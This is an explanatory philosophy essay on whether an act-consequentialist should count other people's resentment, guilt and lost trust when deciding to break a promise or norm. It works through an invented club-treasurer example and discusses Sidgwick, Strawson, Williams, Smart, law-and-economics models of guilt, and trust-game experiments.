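# Do other people's moral reactions count? Internalised norms in act-consequentialist choice

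## What does an act-consequentialist count, and where do other people's norms come in?

Act consequentialism is the moral theory that an act is right when no alternative open to the agent has better results. It descends from the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who measured results by happiness, calculated as the pleasure an act brings to everybody minus the pain. Many later consequentialists also count other goods in the total, such as knowledge, friendship or fairness.

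In *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, McElwee lists four questions that a consequentialist has to settle: what to judge (acts, rules, motives, characters), what makes an outcome good, whether it matters how the good is distributed among people, and whether to judge directly by results or indirectly. An act consequentialist judges each act directly by its own results. A rule consequentialist judges acts indirectly, condemning an act when it is forbidden by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Act consequentialists disagree about the other two questions.

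Act-consequentialism counts only results, so a past promise has no weight of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that, on the classic utilitarian view, breaking a promise is wrong because of its later effects on people. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, thought this plainly misdescribed how people think. Someone who keeps a promise because they ought to is thinking about having promised, and usually has no view about the total consequences. Ross accepted that a serious accident would justify missing a trivial appointment, but he attributed this to a stronger duty to relieve distress.

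Ross's best-known case is about whether a small gain in good justifies breaking a promise. In the version in the entry *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, which would produce 1,000 units of good, and then learns that he could produce 1,001 by helping Belinda, to whom he has promised nothing. A utilitarian can reply that Ted should still help Ed, because in the long run broken promises weaken people's confidence in one another and kept ones strengthen it. Ross thought the promise would still bind even if all such effects were counted and breaking it came out slightly ahead. Whether or not he was right, the utilitarian reply means that Ted's calculation, which had been about crops, must also include what other people expect and how they respond when they do not get it.

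### Forecasts and ways of deciding

Agents seldom know the results of their acts in advance. Suppose Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes and kills him. If rightness depends on what actually happens, Alice acted wrongly, though nobody should blame her. Many consequentialists find that hard to accept and judge acts by their expected value instead. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, calculates this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. An act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3 has an expected value of 2 − 1.8, or 0.2.

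The probabilities might come from the agent's own beliefs, the beliefs of the people around them, or the available evidence. In *Direct Consequentialism, Unlimited*, Pettit (2024) favours what the agent could rationally expect, arguing that a test of whether someone was justified in a choice should apply at the time of choosing. This standard also gives people a reason to forecast carefully. Hooker regards the debate between actual and expected results as unsettled. But someone wondering how the neighbours will take a broken promise has only a forecast to go on, so expected value is the natural measure.

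A good act consequentialist need not calculate expected value before each choice. Philosophers separate a standard of rightness, which fixes what makes an act right, from a method of deciding what to do. Similarly, the laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but golfers do not calculate forces before they swing. Hooker gives several reasons why calculating expected value is a bad everyday method. People often do not know their options or the likely outcomes, and finding out can lose them more than it gains. A commuter who spends months comparing two cheap bicycles, walking to work all the while, loses more than the better bicycle could bring. People also bias their estimates in their own favour. Since everybody knows this, if each person felt free to lie, steal or break a promise whenever a private calculation favoured it, others would be wise to trust nobody and spend heavily on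 locks.

So nearly all consequentialists recommend firm habits of honesty, promise-keeping and the like. These habits can lead people to do things that are wrong by the act-consequentialist standard. Hooker imagines an employee whose boss asks whether she left early the day before. The truth will annoy the boss and strain their relationship, and nobody was around to catch her in a lie. She tells the truth anyway, as her training inclines her to. If lying had the higher expected value, she acted wrongly by that standard, even though she used the best available method of deciding. The standard therefore includes a calculation of the good and bad in breaking a promise, whether or not the agent ought to make that calculation on the spot.

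### Norms and the feelings that enforce them

The habits that consequentialists recommend are mostly ones that whole communities share. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and enforce with anything from a disapproving look to ostracism or violence. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) range from the rule against breaking promises to rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation. Children learn many norms that no one deliberately teaches them.

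A common behaviour is not necessarily a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever they expected of others. A norm can also be in force when hardly anyone is seen following it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the kill. They would not have needed to avoid one another if the norm of reciprocity had lapsed. Norms can also be wasteful or cruel, and norms that discriminate against women and minorities have lasted a long time.

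A person has internalised a norm when they follow it from conviction or habit, rather than purely to stay out of trouble, and feel guilt at breaking it and resentment when others do. Hooker contrasts this with memorising a rule, which can leave a person's motives unchanged. The sociologist Talcott Parsons went further and held that a person who has fully internalised a norm conforms whatever the consequences, so outside penalties play no part. Experiments do not support this as a general account of social norms. People's behaviour often follows their beliefs about what others think they ought to do more closely than it follows their own convictions, and norms sometimes collapse quickly. It seems safer to treat internalisation as a matter of degree, and to suppose that most people who sincerely keep a norm also pay attention to what others do and think. Still, internalised norms can influence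 people strongly, and there is some evidence that people who have internalised the norm against breaking promises need self-control to break one.

A person's disposition is a settled tendency to act or feel in a certain way in certain circumstances. The stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is a glass, which is disposed to shatter when struck. On the usual view, it keeps that disposition even when wrapped in packing that would prevent it from breaking. Likewise, a person may be disposed to resent betrayal even if nobody ever betrays them. To have internalised a norm is to be disposed to comply with it, to feel guilty after a lapse, and to resent other people's lapses. A breach can trigger these dispositions, as when a club member hears what the treasurer has done and is angry. It can also change them, as when the same member decides that promises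 about club money are not worth much and begins to treat her own more lightly.

The anger in the first case belongs to a family of feelings that the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes. Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, was writing about free will and whether blame makes sense if earlier causes fix everything people do. He proposed to look first at the feelings of people who have dealings with one another. If someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but only the contempt will make me resent it in that way. The feeling responds to the attitude behind the act. Resentment is the victim's own response. Miller (2014), in *“Freedom and Resentment” and Consequentialism*, explains that in Strawson's scheme indignation is resentment on behalf of somebody else, and guilt is the same sort of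 response turned on oneself. Strawson's full list, which McGeer sets out in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, also includes gratitude, forgiveness, shame and certain kinds of pride and love. Another philosopher, R. Jay Wallace, would limit the list to resentment, indignation and guilt, because these three involve a belief that someone has violated a demand. These three also add the most to the bad consequences of breaking a norm.

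### Sidgwick's list

The classical utilitarian Sidgwick took these feelings into account long before Strawson named them. In *Methods of Ethics* (Book IV, chapter V, section 2), he considers a utilitarian who has concluded that some accepted moral rule is worse than another that might replace it. He observes that common morality is a kind of unwritten legislation with no parliament to amend it, so individuals have to change it by acting on their own. Before breaking the old rule, such a person has to estimate several drawbacks of doing so.

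One consideration is disapproval, which hurts the agent and people connected with the agent, and their happiness counts like anybody else's. It also leaves the agent with less power to do good in other ways. Sidgwick does not think this decisive, since moral reformers regularly face such penalties, which range from slight distrust to complete exclusion. Their severity depends partly on timing. Reformers who wait a few years, until others have begun to see for themselves that the rule is inexpedient, may face only mild disapproval for conduct that would have ruined them earlier.

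Sidgwick gives more weight to the effect of the example on others. The new rule may be too subtle for most people, or demand more self-control than they have. Even if it is a better rule, onlookers may learn that the old rule can be broken without acquiring the habit meant to replace it, because it is "easier to pull down than to build up". Sidgwick also thought that violating any generally recognised rule gives some encouragement to lawlessness in general, as breaking one law tends to weaken respect for the others.

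Sidgwick also counts effects on the agent's own mind. Inherited and trained habits mostly push people towards what reason would recommend anyway, and they help when temptation is strong, so weakening them is risky. He then partly withdraws this point, because the habit of acting rationally is the best habit of all, and old sentiments that clash with a sincerely held principle tend to fade. They would hardly be worth counting without the support they get from other people's sympathy. That support is the last item, and he calls it a consideration of great importance. Most people find it far easier to keep a rule whose force everyone around them feels than one they have made for themselves, so anyone who dulls their own response to that shared feeling makes the rest of their duties harder to perform.

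Acting on principle against public opinion can also do good, because it is striking proof of conviction and may advertise the principle. But it is unlikely to advertise the principle if the breach also suits the agent's convenience, because observers will attribute it to selfishness. Sidgwick declined to estimate the general force of these considerations, which he thought varied without limit from case to case. He concluded only that they form an "important rational check" on innovations that conflict with the existing code. Someone who merely adds a stricter rule for themselves risks none of the disadvantages of breaking the code, unless they start condemning everyone who will not join in.

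### Mara's promise

Sidgwick's agent is a reformer with a better rule to offer, but most people who think of breaking a norm just see a chance to do more good this once. In an invented example, Mara, the treasurer of a residents' club, has collected money from the members and promised to spend it on a garden. She then finds that a local clinic could use the money to do 40 units more good than the garden would, counting only what the money does. If she sends it to the clinic, the members will resent it, a loss of 15 units, and she will feel guilty, a loss of 3. She will also have to teach her daughter and her fellow volunteers all over again to keep their word about other people's money, a loss of 8.

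The units measure overall good on a single scale, and every figure is an expected value. We don't have such precise figures in real cases, and philosophers have no agreed way of comparing the strength of different people's feelings. The theory is impartial, so Mara's guilt counts as much as equal distress in anyone else. To keep the sum short, we assume for now that she loses no power to do good elsewhere and that her own habits are unaffected, which sets two of Sidgwick's items at zero.

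| Quantity | What it measures | In Mara's case |
|---|---|---|
| Direct gain | How much better breaking the norm is before anyone's reaction, training or habits enter the sum | +40 |
| Reaction cost | The harm done by the resentment, indignation and guilt that the breach causes | −18 (15 + 3) |
| Training cost | The effort and distress of teaching a norm, or of repairing or replacing it after a breach | −8 |
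| Total so far | | +14 |
| Habit effect | The change the act makes, by example, in how other people behave later, for good or ill | unknown |

On these figures, the reactions and the re-teaching cancel nearly two-thirds of the direct gain from breaking the promise, but breaking it is still better by 14. If the habit effect is a loss of more than 14, keeping the promise is the better act.

Philosophers dispute every entry in the table: whether 40 is a fair measure of the gain when it requires breaking a promise, whether resentment and guilt should count at all, how much of the re-teaching to attribute to this one act, and whether Mara could ever estimate the last line.

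## Do resentment and indignation count like any other harm?

In Mara's calculation, the members' resentment counts as −15, on the same scale as the good the clinic would do. The argument for this is that resentment is unpleasant, it comes with a frustrated wish that she had kept her word, and neither would exist if she had planted the garden. Act consequentialism does not exclude a bad result for being a moral feeling. A member who lies awake furious with the treasurer loses a night's sleep, just like one kept awake by a neighbour's drums.

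The members' distress is a result of Mara's moving the money, even though it comes about through their own responses, and she can foresee it. The members' own conduct can also be judged by its results. Zimmerman (2022), in *Bain's Theory of Moral Judgment and the Development of Mill's Utilitarianism*, describes a reading of Mill on which blaming someone is itself an act, which people ought to do only when it does good. Zimmerman doubts that Mill held this view, but an act consequentialist can. If shouting at Mara would only make everyone miserable, the members would be wrong to shout, but she still has to predict whether they will.

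### Two accounts of the harm

A hedonist about welfare such as Bentham counts only pleasure and pain, so resentment matters according to how bad it feels and how long it lasts. Fury that fades within days counts for less than a grudge that makes club meetings unpleasant for ten years.

Preference accounts measure welfare by whether people get what they want. The members wanted Mara to keep her promise, and she broke it. But they may not want to be rid of their resentment. A member might well refuse a pill that would make her indifferent to what Mara did, because she would rather mind. So a preference theorist mostly counts the broken promise, whereas a hedonist counts the resentment.

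According to hedonism, a member who has moved abroad and never hears what happened to the money has lost nothing, but on the simplest preference account she is worse off. Many people find it hard to believe that she could be worse off without ever noticing, and some preference theorists avoid this implication by counting only preferences about a person's own life. If Mara does count the absent member's wish, she should subtract the harm of frustrating it from the direct gain, because the breach does that harm before anybody reacts.

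### Tastes for fairness

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defended this way of counting for public policy in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002). They argued that the choice of policy should depend only on how well off it leaves people, and that giving fairness weight of its own can lead to policies that leave everybody worse off. They accepted that people care about fairness, but they treated this as a taste like any other. If someone hates to see a swindler go free, punishing the swindler adds to that person's welfare, just as good wine adds to the welfare of someone who likes wine. On their view, analysts should estimate how much it adds from evidence of how strongly the person feels, without giving any weight to their own moral opinions.

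On this view, Mara counts the members' anger as 15 in her sum because they mind that much, and she would also count an equally strong disappointment about a cancelled concert as 15.

Critics reply that convictions differ from tastes. A wine drinker who comes to like beer just as much has lost nothing, and does not think her earlier preference was a mistake. The resentful member, by contrast, thinks that Mara did wrong, and that it would have been wrong even if the members had cared less. She takes her resentment to be a response to the wrong, so an account on which the resentment makes the act bad gets the explanation backwards. The account also implies that Mara may break her word to easy-going people more readily than to touchy ones.

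The critics seem right about what the member believes, but her anger still counts in the sum, because a bad night is bad whatever opinion caused it. However, if Ross was right that a promise is binding in itself, the sum leaves out the main thing wrong with breaking one, and no amount of resentment added to the sum can make up for that omission.

### When a reaction belongs in the sum

A reaction counts only if it would differ between the options. Suppose 5 of the 15 units come from members who dislike Mara and would otherwise be just as angry about how she laid out the flower beds. Those 5 units occur whatever she does, so only 10 count against sending the money to the clinic.

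Other people also have to learn of the act before they can resent it, whereas Mara's guilt doesn't depend on anyone finding out. The figure of 15 is an expected value, which might combine a 75% chance that the members find out with 20 units of resentment if they do.

The reaction also can't include a loss that is already in the sum. The members lose a garden, but the direct gain of 40 already accounts for that, because it measures how much more good the clinic would do than the garden. If 4 of the 15 units were disappointment at having nowhere to sit in summer, Mara would be counting the garden twice, and the right figure would be 11, covering only the members' anger at how she treated them. Strawson similarly separates the pain of a trodden hand from resentment at being treated with contempt.

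People also react when norms are kept. If the clinic's patients would feel 6 units of indignation on hearing that the club preferred flower beds, then breaking the promise adds a net 12 units of harm from reactions, not the 18 Mara counted. The members' gratitude for a kept promise would count in favour of keeping it. Mara could easily overlook the patients, since angry members will come to her door and the patients may not.

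Some members may enjoy condemning her, since a scandal gives them something to talk about and lets them feel superior. A hedonist like Bentham has to set this enjoyment against the distress, so a breach becomes slightly less bad the more people enjoy denouncing it. Consequentialists with a longer list of goods can refuse to value that kind of pleasure, but they then need to explain why the unpleasant part of the same reaction should count in full. There is also a dispute about reactions that rest on a mistake, as the members' would if they thought Mara had pocketed the money.

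### Reinforcing, tipping and losing

If reactions to the breach do 18 units of harm, as in Mara's original figures, and we leave out training and habits, the effect of those reactions on the verdict depends on the direct gain.

| How much good the clinic would do | Direct gain | Reaction cost | Total | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly less than the garden | −5 | −18 | −23 | Keep the promise |
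| Slightly more than the garden | +10 | −18 | −8 | Keep the promise |
| Much more than the garden | +40 | −18 | +22 | Break the promise |

When the clinic would do less good than the garden, Mara could reach the same verdict without counting people's reactions, which strengthen the case for it. Many temptations to break a promise are probably like this, because breaking it would mostly benefit the person who made it and do little for anyone else.

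When the direct gain is 10, the reactions change what Mara should do. Without them she should send the money to the clinic, but the distress of a broken promise would exceed the extra good the clinic would do, so she should not send it.

When the gain is 40, the clinic's advantage outweighs the reactions. The members' anger is still a harm, and Mara has reason to reduce it by explaining herself, apologising or raising the money for the garden some other way. If one of these would easily reduce the anger, doing it as well as sending the money is better than just sending the money.

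If the harm from people's reactions is fixed at 18 units, it changes the verdict only when the direct gain is between 0 and 18. But this harm is summed over people, so it grows with the audience. If the local paper runs the story and 1,000 readers are each annoyed by 0.03 of a unit, they add another 30 units, and even a gain of 40 is less than the total harm of 48. How far the news will travel may therefore matter more to Mara's decision than how angry any one member will be.

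### Guilt and shame as social costs

Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2026) apply the same reasoning to legal rules in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*. They treat both emotions as harms to society that lawmakers should weigh alongside the harm done by the offence. The prospect of guilt stops some people from breaking a rule, which saves money on policing, but those who break it anyway feel worse, and their distress benefits nobody.

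The model concerns litter. People feel some guilt about littering whether or not it is illegal, and some extra guilt if it is. In a worked example from the 2025 draft by Ayres and colleagues, a person gains 3 units by dropping litter and costs other people 6. Passing a law against it costs 1, nobody enforces the law, and breaking it adds 1 unit of guilt. The result depends on how guilty people would feel without the law:

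- With ordinary guilt of 1, people still litter, because their total guilt of 2 is less than their gain. The law has cost 1 to pass and added 1 unit of guilt, so society is 2 worse off.
- With ordinary guilt of 2, the law brings the total to 3, which is just enough to stop them. Society avoids a net loss of 3 from the litter and 2 units of guilt, and pays 1 for the law, so it gains 4.
- With ordinary guilt of 3 or more, nobody litters anyway, and the law wastes 1.

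Repealing a rule can therefore be an improvement when many people break it anyway and feel bad about it. If a rule does not change someone's behaviour, the distress it causes them is a loss with no offsetting benefit. Kaplow and Shavell (2007) had already allowed for this loss in a model of how much guilt a society should instil. Ayres and colleagues suggest the example of bus fares in New York, which roughly half of riders do not pay. Abolishing the fare would end both the evasion and the guilt, but the city would have to find the money elsewhere, and the change would relieve only riders who had felt guilty.

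Stricter enforcement is better when a small increase would stop people from doing something they already feel bad about. In the same example, suppose the fine is 5 and each unit spent on policing raises the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points. If littering brings 2 units of guilt in all, spending 2 on policing adds an expected fine of 1, and people stop. That saves 5 units for an outlay of 2. If they feel no guilt, stopping them takes 6 units of policing and saves only 3, so it is not worth doing. Ayres and colleagues give texting while driving as an example of something to ban. Participants in one survey rated it more immoral than any other everyday offence on the list, so a ban that works would prevent guilt as well as crashes.

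Shame, unlike guilt, needs an audience, so catching people who will offend anyway adds to their shame. People who obey a rule feel resentment when they see others break it. This makes each breach more harmful, which strengthens the case for a law that would prevent breaches. But people also resent lawbreaking as such, so a law that nobody obeys does additional harm. Resentment supports enforcing a law more consistently than it supports having one, because observers are less angry when offenders are caught. The exception is a crackdown that reveals far more offending than anyone had suspected.

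*Guilt Used for Lawmaking is Heterogeneous and Dynamically Dependent*, a reply in the *Michigan State Law Review*, makes two objections. The first is that the model treats everybody as feeling the same amount of guilt, although guilt varies with upbringing and experience, and few people know how guilty they would feel about an offence they have never committed. The second is that the model treats ordinary guilt as independent of the law, although outlawing something can make people think it wrong. In one survey, people who saw nothing immoral in heavy smoking said they would change their minds if it became a crime. Ayres and colleagues had anticipated the first objection, and report that their main results also hold for a mixed population. The second is harder to answer, because it means a law that fails at first may work later, once people have come to think the outlawed act wrong.

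Mara's problem differs from the lawmaker's because her breach does good, whereas littering in the model does more harm than good even before anyone feels guilt or resentment. Those feelings can therefore only strengthen the case against littering. Mara also cannot repeal the norm against breaking promises, and has to treat the members' feelings as largely fixed.

### Lost trust

People who disapprove of an act may also stop cooperating with the person who did it. Sidgwick counted this as a loss of power to do good, and Mara's sum set that loss at zero for simplicity. In related work, psychologists have tested whether people trust someone who approves of breaking a moral rule for the greater good.

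Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told American participants how another person had answered a moral dilemma. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large stranger off a bridge into its path. One person approved of pushing him because it is better to save five lives than one. Another said that killing people is "just wrong, even if it has good consequences". Participants then played a trust game in which they could send up to 30 cents to the person whose answer they had been told. The experimenter multiplied the amount sent, and the recipient chose how much to return.

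The effect size *d* in the table is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual answers. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Dilemma | Participants | Share sent to someone who rejected the killing | Share sent to someone who approved of it | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, imaginary money | 219 | 63% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Footbridge, real money | 144 | 59% | 40% | 0.46 |
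| Trapdoor (a switch drops the stranger) | 101 | 67% | 56% | 0.30 |
| Side track (the trolley is diverted and kills one worker) | 122 | 53% | 59% | 0.17, not significant |
| Wounded soldier who begs not to be left to torturers | 145 | 51% | 64% | 0.33 |

A larger repeat of the footbridge experiment, with about 380 participants, gave a smaller effect of 0.31. Everett and colleagues think that people distrust those who would use a person as a mere means, as happens in the footbridge and trapdoor killings but not when the trolley is diverted. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested a simpler worry, that someone who judges by consequences might break a rule when dealing with you. Participants rated someone who approved of pushing the stranger as more moral if that person had found the choice very difficult (*d* = 0.55), but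 they did not send that person significantly more money.

The experiments are only indirect evidence about Mara, because the other players had given an opinion about an imaginary killing, not broken a promise. Her case is closer to helping strangers at the expense of people one has ties to. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) examined this alongside harmful sacrifice in four studies with 2,086 participants. People preferred a friend or spouse who puts those close to them first, but had no such preference for a political leader. A club treasurer is somewhere between a friend and a political leader.

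FORRT's catalogue of repeated experiments, in its entry *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists a 2017 replication of the footbridge result by Bostyn and Roets as successful. In *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be ...*, Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018) tested whether the distrust was deserved, using the trapdoor dilemma and real money with 240 participants. People sent more to someone who had rejected the killing (69% against 58%), but those who had rejected it returned about the same share of the money they received as those who had approved (33% against 34%).

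When a player in that game sent 20 cents, the partner received 60 and returned about 20, whichever kind of partner it was. Players who refused to send anything therefore saved nothing on average and cost their partners about 40 cents, so unjustified distrust can do as much damage as justified distrust.

Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, found a different pattern. They recruited 1,400 people but analysed only 930, because many failed a comprehension question that the researchers later thought confusing. In their dilemma, gas is leaking into a hospital room full of patients, and the ventilation would send it to a single soldier instead. Each participant played eight trust games with partners who had accepted or rejected the sacrifice, and could send up to 10 credits in each. Participants who accepted the sacrifice themselves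 sent about 2.7 credits more to partners who agreed with them than to partners who did not, and those who rejected it sent about 1.5 more. Having three patients instead of ten changed transfers by less than half a credit. Most participants accepted the sacrifice, so partners who accepted it received more trust overall.

This was a single scenario, but pilot data on the footbridge case showed the same pattern. In the 2016 experiments, by contrast, participants who approved of pushing the stranger mostly showed no preference either way. If the newer result holds for promises, how much trust Mara loses depends heavily on how many members would have sent the money to the clinic themselves. Those who would have may trust her more than before, unless they mind that she did it without asking.

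## Should feelings count when they rest on a mistake or a bad norm?

If Mara has her figures right and her example does little harm, sending the money to the clinic is right by act-consequentialist standards. Members who resent her because they think she did wrong are then mistaken, and so is Mara if she feels guilty. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a consistent utilitarian has to leave such feelings out of the sum, which goes further than the tempting view that they should weigh less than a toothache.

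Smart and Williams (1973) each wrote half of *Utilitarianism for and against*, with J. J. C. Smart defending utilitarianism and Williams attacking it. Williams thought that utilitarians would have to ignore their moral feelings, and that this counted against their theory.

### Jim, George and the prejudiced majority

In the better known of Bernard Williams's two cases, Jim is on a botanical expedition in South America when he comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers, picked at random as a warning to protesters. As a guest's privilege, the captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Otherwise the soldiers will kill all twenty. The villagers beg him to accept. In the other case, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can have a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses,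 a more zealous chemist will take the job.

A utilitarian seems bound to say that Jim should shoot and George should take the job. One way to escape these answers is to add the agent's own feelings to the sum, since Jim may be wretched for years. Williams argued that a utilitarian cannot consistently do this:

1. Suppose that an act has the best results when we leave moral feelings out of the sum.
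2. A utilitarian then regards the act as right.
3. If the agent feels terrible because he thinks he did wrong, he is mistaken, and from a utilitarian point of view his feeling is irrational.
4. Irrational feelings do no good, so a utilitarian should not encourage them, and "to give them a lot of weight is to encourage them".
5. A utilitarian should therefore give them little weight, or none.

Even if Jim's misery counts fully, it is one man's misery weighed against nineteen lives. George's feelings are a larger share of what is at stake in his case, so leaving them out could matter more.

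If Jim refuses, people may accuse him of what Williams calls "self-indulgent squeamishness". Williams thought this a powerful charge, but he denied that it gives Jim a consideration he had overlooked. If Jim is not a utilitarian, he takes his horror as a sign that shooting the man would be wrong. The accuser tells him to see it as an unpleasant experience to avoid, but that does not settle whether the shooting would be wrong. If Jim is a utilitarian, he already sees his horror that way and knows how little it weighs against the lives he could save.

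So far the argument allows such feelings a small weight. To show that they should have none, Williams describes a society with a racial minority that harms nobody. The other citizens are so prejudiced that they find seeing these people, or even knowing they are there, very disagreeable. Attempts to reduce the prejudice would be slow and would probably fail, and someone proposes removing the minority. Williams gives no figures, but suppose that removal would take 500 units of wellbeing from each of 1,000 people and spare each of a million others 1 unit of discomfort. The relief of 1,000,000 units would exceed the loss of 500,000, so a utilitarian who counts every unpleasant feeling has to favour removal.

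Williams thought that utilitarians should be embarrassed by both this conclusion and the grounds for it. Thorough utilitarians would not have these feelings, or would discount them if they did, so it seems unreasonable for them to give the same feelings full weight in other people. They could avoid the conclusion by ignoring any pain that people have "just because they hold views which are by utilitarian standards irrational". But a utilitarian who adopts this principle to protect the minority also has to apply it to Jim's and George's feelings.

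The principle would also apply to Mara's club. She would drop all 18 units of loss from reactions but keep the 8 for re-teaching, because someone has to do that work. Sending the money would then be better by 32 units instead of 14, and keeping the promise would be the better act only if the habit effect were a loss of more than 32.

### A mistaken pain is still a pain

A child who lies awake because she thinks there is a monster in the wardrobe is wrong about the monster, but her parents should still count her fear when they decide whether to leave the light on. Utilitarians have traditionally treated all unhappiness this way, as Williams acknowledges.

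Smart held to the traditional view even in a very odd case. He imagined a universe whose only inhabitant falsely believes that other beings are in torment and is delighted by the thought. He compared it with an empty universe and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but is sad about it. Smart preferred the universe with the deluded sadist, who is happy and has nobody to harm. He thought the case disgusts us because sadists in our own world nearly always do harm, much as a person who got an electric shock with every taste of cheese would come to loathe cheese. The sad inhabitant is the closer parallel to Mara's members. That sadness rests entirely on a mistake, and Smart still counted it as a reason to prefer the sadist's universe.

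The word "irrational" in step 3 can mean that a feeling rests on a false belief, or that it does no good. A fear of flying may be irrational in both senses, but a family in which someone is afraid to fly still has a reason to go by train if the journey is not much longer. The irrationality gives them an extra reason to cure the fear if they can do it easily. Similarly, if Mara can persuade some members before she sends the money, she doesn't have to count their resentment, because they never feel it, but she still has to count everyone else's.

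Williams himself thought that a utilitarian should count some effects of confusion. In his view, people who follow an example into doing harm must have misread it, but the harm still counts. He could reply that this harm falls on other people, whereas the pain of a mistaken moral feeling falls on the person who is mistaken. But utilitarians do not usually ignore people's suffering just because their own mistakes caused it.

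Step 4 moves from not encouraging a feeling to not counting it, but these are different. A father may refuse to buy sweets for a screaming toddler because giving in would lead to more screaming. He can count today's misery in full and still refuse, because he also counts the misery of future tantrums. If he gave today's misery no weight, he would still refuse here, but he would also wrongly refuse on a day when the child is feverish and will remember nothing, so giving in would not encourage later tantrums.

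The claim that thorough utilitarians would discount such feelings in themselves is also doubtful. Take a man who has given up his religion but still feels guilty if he works on the sabbath. He might work when a patient needs him and rest when he has only filing to do. He is then giving the guilt some weight, as he would any unpleasant feeling.

These replies seem to me to defeat the argument that a utilitarian must ignore mistaken feelings, but they leave the minority in danger. A defender of counting all feelings can say that exile would harm each person by far more than 500 units, or that a majority that gets its way over one minority will soon turn on another. Both points are plausible, but they still make the wrongness of driving people out depend on the number of bigots. Most of us think it would be wrong however many there were.

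### Rewarding outrage

Williams's remark about encouragement is more convincing as a point about incentives. If decision-makers give way to anger, people have something to gain from being angry.

Suppose a village hall has one free evening a week, which would be worth 30 units to a dance class and 25 to a choir. If nobody minds losing, the committee should choose the dancers. But the singers would be furious to lose, which would make them 10 units worse off, while the dancers would not mind. A committee that counts anger gives the evening to the choir, because 25 is more than 30 − 10. By the following year the dancers have learned to be furious too, and losing would make them 12 units worse off. Choosing the choir would now produce 25 − 12 = 13 units and choosing the dancers 30 − 10 = 20, so the dancers get the evening back. The village is 10 units worse off than it would have been if nobody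 had learned that anger sways the committee.

The singers' anger in this example makes their lives worse. The committee should still announce that it will ignore anger if doing so would calm people down. An act consequentialist can recommend this policy while accepting that anger is a harm, because the policy reduces anger.

The policy helps only if people can see that their anger gets results and their feelings respond to that. This may well be true of a public body that makes similar decisions every year. But Mara is deciding once, and the members learned to resent broken promises as children, so counting their anger is unlikely to make them angrier. If they did learn something from it, the lesson might be useful, because treasurers are more careful when members care about promises. By contrast, in Williams's example, a government that gave way would teach the majority that prejudice gets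 results.

### When resentment makes itself correct

According to step 3, people who resent the best act are mistaken. But if the resentment an act causes outweighs its direct gain, a different act is best, so the belief that an act is wrong can become true because people hold it.

In a different hypothetical club, breaking some norm would bring a direct gain of 10. The 15 members are all act consequentialists. They resent an act only when they judge it wrong, and each then suffers 1 unit.

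| What the members think of the act | Direct gain | Resentment | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is wrong | +10 | −15 | −5 | Wrong |
| It is right | +10 | 0 | +10 | Right |

If the members all think the act is wrong, they resent it, and the total falls to −5, which makes it wrong. If they all think it is right, nobody resents it, and the total is +10, which makes it right. Either opinion is correct once all the members share it, so they cannot decide between the two by calculating more carefully. If the members disagree, the act is wrong when more than 10 of them think it is.

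The person considering the act has an easier problem, because she needs only to forecast what the members will think, which she can do without deciding what they ought to think. If the chance that they will all resent the act is *p*, its expected total is 10 − 15*p*, so she should go ahead when *p* is below two-thirds.

The members would be better off if they didn't mind the act, because they would then get the 10 units. If they are sure to mind, a well-meaning agent won't do it and they get nothing. Their norm is bad, though replacing it may do some harm.

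Williams's argument avoids circularity by working out the best act without counting feelings, then treating any feeling that conflicts with the result as a mistake. But an act consequentialist who counts feelings will not accept that an act is right until other people's resentment of it has been counted. When the resentment is large enough to change the verdict, the argument works only if that resentment doesn't count, which is what it was meant to prove.

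Real club members resent a broken promise as a wrong in itself, without first asking whether act consequentialism condemns it, so the circularity does not arise. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin considered a similar feeling in a 1976 essay on university admissions for The New York Review of Books. Applicants whom a law school rejects for low test scores may feel insulted, but he did not think that this makes the selection unjust. He asked whether the insult responds to some feature that would condemn the policy "even if the insult were not felt". If Ross was right about promises, the members' resentment passes this test. For an act consequentialist, it passes only if breaking the promise has bad results apart from the resentment, and in the 15-member club there are none.

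### Excluding antisocial and external preferences

Some utilitarians have tried to protect the minority by excluding only the objectionable feelings. The economist John Harsanyi, who measured welfare by preferences, first replaced the preferences people show with those they would have if they knew the facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. Members who believe that Mara pocketed the money would lose that complaint. He then excluded antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarian morality rests on goodwill towards everybody, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

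Although resentment is on this list, Harsanyi seems to have had ill will in mind. A member who wants Mara to suffer bears her ill will, but one who wishes she had kept her word, or wants an apology, may not. The filter also applies to what people want, so it is of little use to a hedonist, who would still count a spiteful person's misery.

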